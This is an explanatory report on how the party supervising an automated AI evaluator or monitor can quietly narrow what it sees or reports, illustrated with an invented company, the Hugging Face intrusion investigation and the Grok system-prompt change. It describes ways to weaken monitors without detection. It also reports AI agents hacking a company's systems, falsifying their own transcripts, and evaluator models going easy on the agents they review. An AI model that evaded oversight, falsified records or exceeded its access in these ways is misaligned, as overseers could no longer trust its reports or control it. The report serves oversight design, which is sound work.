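# Protecting AI evaluators from being quietly narrowed by the party that supervises them

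## What an automated evaluator does and who controls it

An automated evaluator is an AI system that judges, monitors or audits something, usually another AI system, and reports what it finds. AI companies use them largely because they have more material than people can read. Much of this material comes from AI agents, which are programs in which a language model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. A large developer runs agents millions of times in a few months. Each run leaves a transcript of what the agent read, wrote and did, and a single transcript can be longer than a shelf of books. Staff can read a sample of these transcripts, but only another model can read them all.

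An automated evaluator's supervisor is the party that configures it, gives it access and can stop it. This is often the company whose systems the evaluator examines. The recipient is whoever should act on the evaluator's report, which may be a board, a regulator, an outside assessor or the public. Because the report usually passes through the supervisor, the supervisor can reduce what the evaluator examines or reports without the recipient being able to tell, which this report calls quiet narrowing. Financial auditors and public inspectors have long faced similar pressure from the organisations they examine, but a company can't copy or retrain a human inspector as it can an automated evaluator.

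### Graders, monitors and investigators

A grader scores outputs against set criteria. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses one in its automated behavioural audit, a broad test of how a model acts in awkward situations. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method as Anthropic applied it to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, reports that Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One model plays the user and simulates the results of the tested model's tools. A separate judge model serves as the grader, scoring the tested model's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions, including safety and honesty. The judge can score only the behaviour that the sessions bring out.

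Monitors read what agents do in ordinary work and raise alerts. OpenAI runs one on the coding agents its own staff use. According to OpenAI's account, reported by IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories (full records of individual runs) in its first five months. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because OpenAI was deliberately testing the system, and two internal teams reviewed these. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is only partly reassuring, because employees report only what they notice, and the monitor is meant to catch what they miss.

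An investigator has more freedom. It searches records or probes a model, follows up what it finds and writes a conclusion. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes early versions. One agent had to uncover a goal that researchers had trained a model to hide, and it succeeded 42% of the time. Another held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. By August 2026, people investigating a real incident were giving such agents a large share of the work.

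In many of these cases one company fills nearly every role. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude Opus 5, ran the evaluator and reported in July 2026 that the model was its most aligned to date on the behavioural audit. But the developer and the evaluator's operator can be different companies, as when Anthropic ran its auditing agent on OpenAI's models as well as its own in 2025. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) draws on organisational theory to argue for separating the production of outputs from their evaluation. It also points out that operators can copy, replace or reconfigure agents, so accountability has to rest on identifiable people or organisations and on records of what the agents did. On that view, whether an evaluator is independent depends on who operates it.

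### The path of one report

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, afterwards spent six days on OpenAI's premises as external assessors, studying how the agents had behaved. Automated evaluators, called "analysis agents", did much of the reading for them and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the process in enough detail to follow a report from the first data to publication.

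Supervision was split between the human investigators, who wrote the analysis agents' instructions, and OpenAI, which controlled the premises, the data and access to the model.

METR and OpenAI had to agree on what to ask before any agent read anything, and on July 29 they settled on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this type, and OpenAI requested the seventh. OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans for repair.

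OpenAI then supplied the evidence. The investigators, who made three visits, could not draw data from its infrastructure themselves, but they could ask for more. They began with about 80 selected transcripts and about 150,000 entries from a message board on which the agents had communicated. On request, OpenAI added some 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. It had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check for gaps, the investigators took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. At first they could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of agent activity. It provided a much fuller collection for the third visit. The investigators estimated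 that the final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. An analysis agent given only the first collection could have missed most of what happened even if it made no mistakes.

The investigators controlled the instructions and criteria. They ran twelve "sweeps" over the full set, each looking for one behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans or to alert them. For every relevant entry, GPT-5.6 Sol had to explain the context, add a subcategory where one applied, and rate the entry's importance from 1 to 5 with a justification. The investigators had developed the scoring rubric with AI help. The wording of a sweep greatly affected what it found. An earlier sweep for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. After finding examples in follow-up work, the investigators added a sweep for tampering and then found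 at least 96 affected transcripts. The new sweep still missed some cases they knew about.

They also depended on OpenAI for the run itself, using an estimated $400,000 in free credits. OpenAI raised the limit on how fast they could process text from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute, and switched off the cybersecurity filters that had initially interfered. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts access and tokens from the companies. A lower speed limit would have shrunk the investigation without any change to its instructions.

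Analysis agents read the highest-rated entries along with random samples and wrote up their conclusions, producing well over a thousand pages. The human investigators turned this material into findings in a hurry. They spot-checked what they could, but they write that for three of the twelve sweeps they did not have time in the final visit to read and use much of the analysis.

The draft then went to OpenAI for review. The agreed terms let the investigators describe the scope and conditions of their work at a high level, and let OpenAI redact any other non-public information. OpenAI gave feedback on the first draft on August 2, and returned the second with feedback and redactions on August 12. The third draft, dated August 19, went through two more rounds of review. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. Their private report had quoted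 over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only thirty of them to be quoted, and some of the others appear as marked paraphrases. The published version opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the text.

Outsiders had the most control over delivery, because the investigators published under their own names. Their report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own account, which the investigators had not seen beforehand. Many evaluation results reach the public less directly, in the "system card" that a company issues with a new model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) found that these cards can give little detail about how evaluators reached their results. Evaluators told NPR that the field has no standard for what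 a report should include or leave out.

### Why some filtering is legitimate

Publishing the analysis agents' thousand pages unedited would have been a mistake. Wijk and colleagues rate the agents' judgment and reliability as significantly worse than human researchers'. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while making an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt, in a post that Mother Jones quoted, called the outputs "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say that without AI help they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

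Some errors favored the agents being analyzed, as GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an analysis agent failed to spell out that an act was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, reviewing the matter, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the act. The investigators noticed no instance of the analysis agents lying, but could not rule it out. A second AI opinion may therefore be a poor check on the first. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related worry about Anthropic's evaluators, which come largely from the same model family as the model they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

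A supervisor needs to be able to discard false findings, but it also has reasons to withhold true ones. Transcripts can contain trade secrets or name other companies whose part in an incident is not yet public, and a detailed finding about a security hole can help attackers. The terms for human assessors recognise such grounds. In November 2026 Mother Jones reported that Apollo Research, which was to work inside OpenAI for four months, had accepted that OpenAI could withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. Time also limits what an evaluation covers. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, narrowed its assessment of an OpenAI model after agreeing to five business days and then, according to NPR, received four.

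Any of these reasons can also serve as an excuse. A recipient can weigh a reason only after learning that something is missing, so whether narrowing is quiet depends on what the recipient can tell, whatever the supervisor's motive. A security team that deletes a dangerous detail with the best intentions and leaves no trace has still narrowed the report quietly. By this measure the Hugging Face investigation did fairly well. Readers know the dates, the excluded topics, the reason for most redactions and the sweeps that went largely unread. The investigators also disclose an influence that no redaction mark would show. They write that their awareness of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their substantive claims.

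In an open halt, the supervisor stops an evaluation or withholds a report, and the recipient is told. The recipient may learn nothing about the systems being evaluated, but knows that an evaluation or report is missing. Supervisors need some power to do this because an evaluator, like any other software, can malfunction or leak data.

### An invented company

For example, an invented company called Northmoor runs AI coding agents internally, and an automated evaluator reads all 10,000 of their transcripts each week. Fifty of these contain a real violation, meaning an agent did something its instructions clearly forbade, such as using a password nobody had given it. Northmoor's security team is the supervisor. It configures the evaluator, reviews its findings and sends a weekly report to the recipient, the board's safety committee.

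One violation in 200 transcripts is a high rate, chosen for easy arithmetic. OpenAI's moderate alerts came to at most about one in 20,000 trajectories, though the number of alerts can differ from the number of real violations.

Suppose the evaluator catches 40 of the 50 violations and wrongly flags 100 of the 9,950 harmless transcripts. The security team then has 140 flags to read, most of them mistaken. If the team checks them carefully, discards the 100 false alarms and tells the committee it did so, the committee receives 40 real findings and knows how the team arrived at them. The evaluator failed to detect the other ten violations, but nobody suppressed anything.

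Suppose that ten of the 40 real findings concern a product close to release, and the team files them with the false alarms. The committee then reads a report of 30 violations and 110 false alarms, which looks the same as the report from an honest week in which the evaluator caught only 30. If the team had instead switched the evaluator off for the week and told the committee, the committee would have had no findings, but it could have asked why. At a real company nobody would know the figure of 50, so the committee could not tell from the total that any findings were missing.

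## How a supervisor can narrow an evaluator

Northmoor's security team hid ten findings by filing them with the false alarms. This is risky, because the findings stay in the team's records and anyone who rereads them can see that they are real. A supervisor that acts earlier can prevent the evaluator from producing the findings at all. It can do this at every stage, from setting the evaluator's scope to switching it off, and at almost every stage an honest supervisor has to make the same kinds of adjustment.

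### Scope, evidence and sampling

The supervisor first decides which systems, dates and kinds of behaviour the evaluator covers. Northmoor could restrict its evaluator to agents working on released products, so that nobody checks the experimental ones. It could truthfully explain that reading transcripts costs money and that released products affect more people. A written scope is good evidence of the restriction if the recipient sees it, as readers of the Hugging Face investigation could. But for an automated evaluator, the real scope may be a list of folders that a program opens each night. If an engineer removes a folder from the list, the next report has the same title and layout as the last. The number of transcripts covered will fall, but growth in the remaining folders can hide the drop.

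The supervisor can also narrow an evaluator by giving it less evidence, without changing its scope. Northmoor might strip the agents' reasoning from the transcripts for confidentiality, or truncate long transcripts to save on processing. The evaluator judges only what it receives, and a truncated transcript may show no sign that its worst part is missing. Researchers can do this without meaning to. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had AI judges compare answers from ten models and capped each answer at 2,048 tokens. The cap cut off some of the longer answers, and Ayyagari warns that some of the measured agreement between judges is sensitive to this. Finding missing evidence usually requires a second record for comparison, such as the agents' message board that the Hugging Face investigators had.

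Sampling saves money too. Suppose Northmoor's evaluator reads a random 5% of the week's 10,000 transcripts, and ten of the 10,000 contain violations involving the product close to release. Each of those ten has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing them all is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Even an honest team will therefore often have nothing to report about that product. A dishonest team can draw again if the first sample includes violations it would rather not report, or weight the draw towards routine jobs. Outsiders can check the draw only if the team kept the full list of transcripts and the random seed, a starting number that lets a computer repeat the selection. They also need to know that the team chose the seed before it saw any results.

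### Instructions and scoring criteria

An evaluator's instructions define what counts as a problem. Northmoor's instructions might tell the evaluator to flag "any" use of a password that nobody gave the agent. If the team changes this to "clear and significant" misuse, it can say that the old wording produced too many trivial flags, and that may well be true. The evidence of the change is a difference of a few words between the old file and the new one, if somebody kept the old one.

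Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured the effect of a change like this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They gave AI judges a safety policy and records of what agents had done, and asked whether each record was safe or unsafe. Replacing a strict version of the policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Across five judges, with 200 records each, only one verdict moved from safe to unsafe. The effect on ordinary material may be smaller, because the researchers deliberately made half of their main sample ambiguous records, which make up only about 10% of the benchmark they drew from. The judges were following the policy they were given, as a useful judge must, so someone looking for a malfunction would find none.

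Rewording a policy can change an evaluator's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. Weng and colleagues also tested rewrites that three human annotators agreed were equivalent to the original policy. Moving the exceptions into a section at the front changed 9.1% of the verdicts of one judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, beyond the changes that came from repeating the same prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge they tested, showed no extra changes under equivalent rewrites, but the lenient policy still changed 59% of its verdicts. Better models may therefore be less sensitive to accidental differences in wording without making it any harder for a supervisor to relax the criteria on purpose.

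A supervisor can exploit accidental narrowing by trying several wordings of the evaluator's prompt and keeping the one that gives the most favourable result. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much the wording could matter. Zhang wrote 12 prompts for a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm, and had it assess six models' answers to 400 potentially harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Prompts with the same structure and framing, differing only in phrasing, produced rates up to 20.1 percentage points apart. A company could run all 12 prompts and publish the lowest figure while still describing its definition of harm accurately.

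The prompt's effect on the measured rate varied a great deal. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points across the 12 prompts. By subject, the rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points, and no other category moved by more than 5.4. Zhang had no human labels to check the results against, so the experiment can't show which prompt was right.

Rewording an evaluator's instructions seems to affect scores on a scale more than simple choices. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, using two wordings for each item. It ran each wording twice so that a judge's disagreement with itself could be subtracted from its disagreement across wordings. Rewording reduced agreement by about 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five, and by about 6 when they answered yes-or-no questions about factual accuracy. Independent reviewers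 had not checked that the paired instructions asked for exactly the same judgment, so some of the reduction may reflect real differences in meaning. In the Hugging Face investigation, ratings on such a scale helped decide which entries the analysis agents read, so even a small shift could have changed the selection.

However, a supervisor can't assume that an evaluator will follow a new instruction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations about health by reversing the criterion a judge used to assess the answers. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases in one set and 32.2% in the other. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them by hand. A supervisor may therefore have to test several versions of an instruction, and each test produces output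 that somebody then has to delete or explain.

A recipient who sees only a total score may not notice any of this. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, first under a benchmark's standard criteria and then under criteria that put accuracy first. The result changed on 26.9% of prompts, 6.7 points more than repetition alone would explain, but the total moved by only half a point because the changes largely cancelled out. When Yorke asked for verdicts without reasoning, which also meant dropping several other instructions, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. A supervisor could defend the shorter format as cheaper, but it removes the explanation a reviewer would use to check a verdict.

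### The Grok instruction

In February 2025, users of the social network X discovered that someone at Elon Musk's company xAI had changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. The change told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok doesn't audit AI systems, but members of the public were asking it to judge who spread false information, and the change restricted the sources it could use.

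eWeek reported that a user asked Grok to print all the instructions it followed when finding sources on who was the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. The list that came back included the new instruction. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits screenshots from a user known as "Wyatt Walls".

Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and chief engineer, confirmed the change. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he blamed an employee who thought it would help and hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. xAI didn't name the employee, so the public has only the company's word for who made the change and why.

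Babuschkin presented the episode as proof that openness worked. In a post that Windows Central reproduced, he wrote that xAI left its system prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asked of Grok. But The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) noted that the prompt told Grok never to display it. Discovery therefore depended on Grok violating that instruction. Babuschkin said the instruction was meant to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident.

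Grok's answers alone could hardly have shown that it had been instructed to ignore certain sources. If an answer left out Musk, the search might have found few relevant sources, the model might have weighed them differently, or the result might have varied by chance. Users who compared many answers might have noticed a pattern, but they would have had to guess at the cause, and xAI could have offered any of these explanations. The instruction named two people and the sources to ignore, which left little room for another explanation. xAI's confirmation that the instruction was real also mattered, because chatbots sometimes invent instructions when a user asks to see them.

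Narrowing is harder to expose in this way when the evaluator is inside a company. Northmoor's safety committee receives a weekly report but cannot question the evaluator, and neither can outside users. Even when users can read an evaluator's prompt, they cannot see restrictions imposed elsewhere. If the xAI employee had removed the same sources from Grok's search system, users could have read every instruction and found nothing wrong.

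xAI promised to publish the system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code, only after a second unauthorised change a few months later. That change had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in conversations, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that xAI had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Users could see the new instruction and object to it, but seeing it gave them no power to change it.

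Most system prompts get no such scrutiny. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,249 instructions from 88 commercial AI products and found that about 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. One instruction told a model to assume that a command had succeeded if the expected output did not appear. An evaluator given a similar instruction could record a failed check as passed. Lin and colleagues accept that secrecy is partly legitimate, since a public prompt can help attackers and competitors, so they propose that independent auditors review prompts in confidence.

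### The alarm threshold

Many evaluators score each transcript and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Suppose Northmoor's 10,000 transcripts again contain 50 violations, and that at a low threshold the evaluator catches 40 of them, with 200 false alarms. The security team then raises the threshold.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 50 | 40 | 20 |
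| False alarms | 200 | 20 |
| Total flags to read | 240 | 40 |
| Precision (share of flags that are real) | 17% | 50% |
| Share of violations caught | 80% | 40% |
| Transcripts classified correctly | 97.9% | 99.5% |

The team can truthfully tell the committee that precision has tripled and that its staff have only a sixth as many flags to read. Even the F1 score, a standard measure that combines precision with the share of violations caught, rises from 0.28 to 0.44. Overall accuracy reaches 99.5%, but an evaluator that never flagged anything would score the same, because it would be wrong only about the 50 violations.

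The change could also be sensible. Of the 200 flags that disappear, 20 are real violations. If each flag takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes 50 hours a week, or two and a half hours for every violation found. That may be too much if the violations are trivial, and very little if one of them involves an agent copying customer data. The committee can't decide whether the time is worth spending without knowing what kinds of violation fall between the old threshold and the new one.

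The team is also unlikely to learn that the share of violations caught has halved, because it doesn't know the true total. It can calculate precision from the flags it reads, so the company can observe only the measure that improves. The best evidence of the change is a full set of scores. If the evaluator stores a score for every transcript, anyone with access can apply the old threshold and count the flags it would have raised. If it stores only the flagged transcripts, the other 20 violations are hard to find among thousands of harmless records.

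### Choice or replacement of the model

Replacing the model underneath an evaluator can change its verdicts even if its instructions and threshold stay the same. Yorke kept the instructions and replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The total score moved by 0.18 points on a 100-point scale, but the result changed on 38.3% of prompts, 19 percentage points more than when Yorke repeated the GPT-4.1 run. The software around the two models also differed, so the model change may not account for the whole effect. Ayyagari listed 15 cases in which one model should beat another. The main judge reproduced 12 of them in every run, but only eight held up under every judge that assessed them.

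Weng and colleagues found that the records on which different judges changed their verdicts barely overlapped, which suggests that each model has its own weak points. A supervisor that tests several models can therefore look for one that misses a particular kind of problem. Supervisors also switch models for many innocent reasons, including price, speed and the arrival of a better model. Sometimes they have no choice. During Ayyagari's study, the cloud platform retired an older version of Gemini that was due to be compared with a newer one.

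A record of the exact model version shows that the evaluator's model was switched, but a product name may not, because a provider can update the model without changing the name. The name also wouldn't reveal that the supervisor had retrained the evaluator to give more agreeable results. If the old model is no longer available, nobody can rerun it on the same transcripts to see what it would have flagged.

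### Repeated runs and selective reporting

A supervisor that dislikes a report can run the same evaluator again and pass on only the more favorable one. Suppose each run independently has an 80% chance of flagging a real violation. The chance that five runs all flag it is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one report doesn't flag the violation. With ten runs, that chance rises to 89%.

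It is harder for a supervisor to get a single report that misses several violations at once. With three independent violations, one run misses all of them 0.8% of the time, and five runs give about a 4% chance of at least one such report. But if the report is split into a shorter one for each violation, the supervisor can choose a different run for each, and the chance of clearing all three rises to 30%.

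These figures are lower if the runs are correlated, meaning that they tend to make the same mistakes. If the evaluator gives the same answer every time, the chance of a clean report stays at 20% however many runs there are. For a case in between, suppose 60% of violations are so plain that every run flags them, while each run independently has a 50% chance of flagging any of the others. A single run still catches 80% on average. The chance of at least one clean report in five runs is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>), or about 39%, and more runs can't raise it above 40%.

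Real judges are more like this mixed case. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. Yagubyan used a setting that allows random variation and varied the order of the answers. On average, 13.6% of runs disagreed with the majority verdict. About three in ten questions produced no disagreement, while for a few the runs split almost evenly.

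Setting a judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero makes its verdicts more consistent, but some still change between runs. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero with the model version fixed. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, mostly on close calls. Yorke, using closely matched models and the same temperature, found that 21.2% of results differed when the same test was rerun. The figure was 43.4% where the judge had called a tie and about 5% where it had a clear preference. Yorke also cites two 2025 studies that found similar inconsistency, by Wei and colleagues in GPT-4o and by Haldar and Hockenmaier in openly available models.

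Most of these judges were choosing between answers, so the rates may not carry over to an evaluator that searches for violations. If the pattern does carry over, reruns would mostly clear borderline findings, which are also the ones a supervisor could most easily defend leaving out. The supervisor can make the runs differ more by changing the prompt between them. When Yagubyan tried a second template with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested.

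Honest supervisors also repeat runs, because a run may crash or its prompt may contain an error, and because several noisy verdicts together are more reliable than one. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. In the Northmoor example, a majority vote over five independent runs would catch the violation 94% of the time. Whether five runs strengthen or weaken the evaluation depends on whether the supervisor committed to a rule for combining them before seeing the results. The extra runs may show up in billing records and the model provider's usage data, but not in a report on a single run.

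### Editing, delay and shutdown

The supervisor can change the wording after the evaluator writes its report. Suppose the evaluator reports that an agent took a password from another team's file and used it to read customer records. Northmoor's security team could shorten this to "an agent accessed files outside its task". The new sentence is accurate, and the committee still receives 40 findings, so counting them would not reveal the change. The team might say that it was protecting customers or making the report easier to read. The evidence of the change is the difference between the draft and the final version, and it is lost if nobody keeps the draft. Human assessors can sometimes mark such cuts, depending on the redaction terms in their contracts.

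A supervisor can narrow an evaluator by delaying its report, even if the text is left intact. If Northmoor releases its product on Friday and the report reaches the committee on Monday, the committee gets every finding, but too late to postpone the release. The team may have needed the time, since checking 240 flags at 15 minutes each takes 60 hours. It may also have used the time to repair the faults and run the evaluator again. Fixing a fault quickly is good practice, but if the committee sees only the second report, it won't learn that the fault existed or how long it lasted. If a report gives the date of every run and its own delivery date, the committee can more easily spot a delay or an earlier run it wasn't shown.

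Switching the evaluator off is easy to notice when the recipient expects a report every week, but much harder when the evaluator reports only problems, because the recipient hears nothing whether the evaluator is off or has found no problems. The evaluator may also have stopped because of an innocent malfunction. System records normally show when it stopped, but the supervisor usually keeps those records. Short interruptions are even harder to detect from outside. If Northmoor's evaluator normally catches 40 violations a week and the team turns it off for one day in seven, it will catch about 34. If violations occur independently, a weekly count that averages 40 will typically vary by about six through chance alone, so the committee could easily mistake the missing day for a slightly better week.

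## Requiring disclosure of what was withheld

When Northmoor's team switched the evaluator off for a day, the safety committee saw only that the week's results were slightly better. If the team had disclosed the gap, the committee could have asked for the missing transcripts, postponed a release or relied less on the report. Suppression loses the same evidence whether or not it is disclosed, but hiding it also removes the recipient's reason to look for that evidence. It can also make the recipient more confident, because fewer findings look like good news.

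A disclosure rule requires the supervisor to tell the recipient that it withheld something, and usually why, without handing over the material. The supervisor can still discard false alarms and protect secrets, so the rule puts little burden on an honest supervisor. Its effectiveness depends on what the recipient concludes from being told that something was withheld. Economists studied that question in the 1980s, mostly with sellers and company managers in mind.

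### What a recipient can infer from silence

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) consider a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to buyers. The seller may stay silent but can't lie. Both papers show that the seller can't hide poor quality by staying silent if buyers know that the seller knows the quality. Economists call this result unravelling.

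Suppose Northmoor's evaluator produces one overall result a week, from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), every value is equally likely, and the committee knows a result always exists. If the committee took silence to mean an average result, 0.5, the team would publish every result above 0.5 and hide the rest. The hidden results would then average 0.25. Once the committee realises this and reads silence as 0.25, the team does better by publishing a result of 0.4 than by hiding it. The team now hides only results below 0.25, which average 0.125, so once the committee adjusts again, the team publishes a result of 0.2 too. This repeats until the committee reads silence as the worst possible result and the team publishes everything better than that, even though no rule requires it.

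Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explains why managers keep bad news to themselves. Managers sometimes have no news and can't prove it, so outsiders can't tell a silent manager with bad news from one with nothing to report.

In Northmoor's case, suppose a result exists with probability p, because in some weeks the evaluator crashes or nobody runs it. The team hides any result below some level x. The committee can hear nothing for two reasons. With probability 1 − p there is no result, and the committee's best guess about the week is the average, ½. With probability p·x there is a result but the team has hidden it, and hidden results average x/2. The committee's estimate after silence is the weighted average of the two:

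[(1 − p)·½ + p·x·(x/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·x]

The team publishes results above this estimate and hides those below it, so the cut-off x has to equal the estimate. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

p·x² + 2(1 − p)·x − (1 − p) = 0

and the solution is x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that a result exists (p) | The team hides results below (x) | Share of all weeks in which it hides one | Chance that a silent week conceals a result |
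|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | no silent weeks |

When p is 0.5, the team can hide even the worst possible result and the committee will treat the week as a 0.41, only slightly below average. Raising p to 0.9 makes the team disclose middling results, but it still hides something about as often as before because it has results more often. Hiding becomes rare only when the committee is almost certain that a result exists. A fixed schedule of reports that the recipient can check therefore helps it more than a general suspicion that evaluations happen.

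The calculation assumes that the team can withhold a result but can't falsify it, so it doesn't cover a team that files real findings as false alarms. It also assumes that publishing takes no resources and that the committee knows p and the spread of results. Finally, it assumes that whether a result exists doesn't depend on how bad it would have been, so it doesn't cover a supervisor that switches the evaluator off because it expects bad results.

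The committee must also infer that silence suggests bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) tested this inference in the laboratory. Some participants knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and others had to guess it. Those who knew the number revealed it when it was good and withheld it when it was bad. Those guessing were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on how wrong they had been. A safety committee rarely gets such feedback, because nobody shows it the findings it missed.

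Finally, the recipient must be able to act. A board committee that distrusts a week without a report can postpone a release, and a regulator with the right powers can demand the data. A member of the public who reads a system card can do little except trust the company less.

Marking redactions does not fully solve the problem either, because some redactions are legitimate. Suppose the committee knows that a result exists, but one result in ten must stay secret for a reason unrelated to how good it is, such as a customer's trade secret. Let p now be the chance that the team is free to publish. The algebra is the same, and at p = 0.9 the team can hide every result below 0.24 among the legitimately secret ones. About two-thirds of the redactions would then be the team's choice. Real cases may be harder, since a serious finding about a security hole is often also the most dangerous to publish.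 The recipient therefore also needs someone it trusts to see the missing part and say whether it matters.

### How auditors report restrictions

Financial auditing has a settled procedure for this in ISA 705, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards many countries use. If a company's management blocks the auditor from getting evidence once the audit has begun, the auditor first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the people who oversee management, usually the company's board, and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails too, the auditor has to change the published opinion.

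The form of the change depends on how much error could go undetected without the missing evidence. Auditors call an error material if it could affect readers' decisions. If the possible errors are material but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for the possible effects of the missing evidence and explains what was missing. If they are material and could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor withdraws where that is practicable and legal. Otherwise it issues a disclaimer, a statement that it can't give an opinion. When management proposes restrictions in advance, a companion standard, ISA 210, requires the auditor to refuse the audit if it believes they would lead to a disclaimer, unless the law requires it to accept.

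These rules address Dye's problem well. The law requires listed companies to be audited, so shareholders know that an audit must exist. The auditor decides whether the restriction matters, and the company can't edit the opinion. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also do not accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has qualified them because the audit's scope was limited, so a company that obstructs its auditor can breach its filing duties.

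A company might want to replace an auditor who is about to object. If it does so in the United States, it must report the change publicly on Form 8-K, under Item 4.01, within four business days. It must state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports contained a qualification or disclaimer. It must also describe any disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit, even a settled one, if it was serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had it not been settled.

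The company must give the former auditor a copy of its account and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with it and, if not, where it disagrees. The company must then file that letter publicly. A company that invents a harmless reason for the change therefore risks being publicly contradicted by its former auditor. The letter doesn't stop the company from changing auditors, and a former auditor may write a bland letter to avoid a dispute. But investors learn of the change within days, and they hear from both the company and the former auditor.

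### What METR could disclose before the September pledges

Human assessors of AI companies work under contracts that differ from job to job. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. Three assessments involving METR in 2026 show how much the terms of disclosure varied.

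METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information it could use, METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

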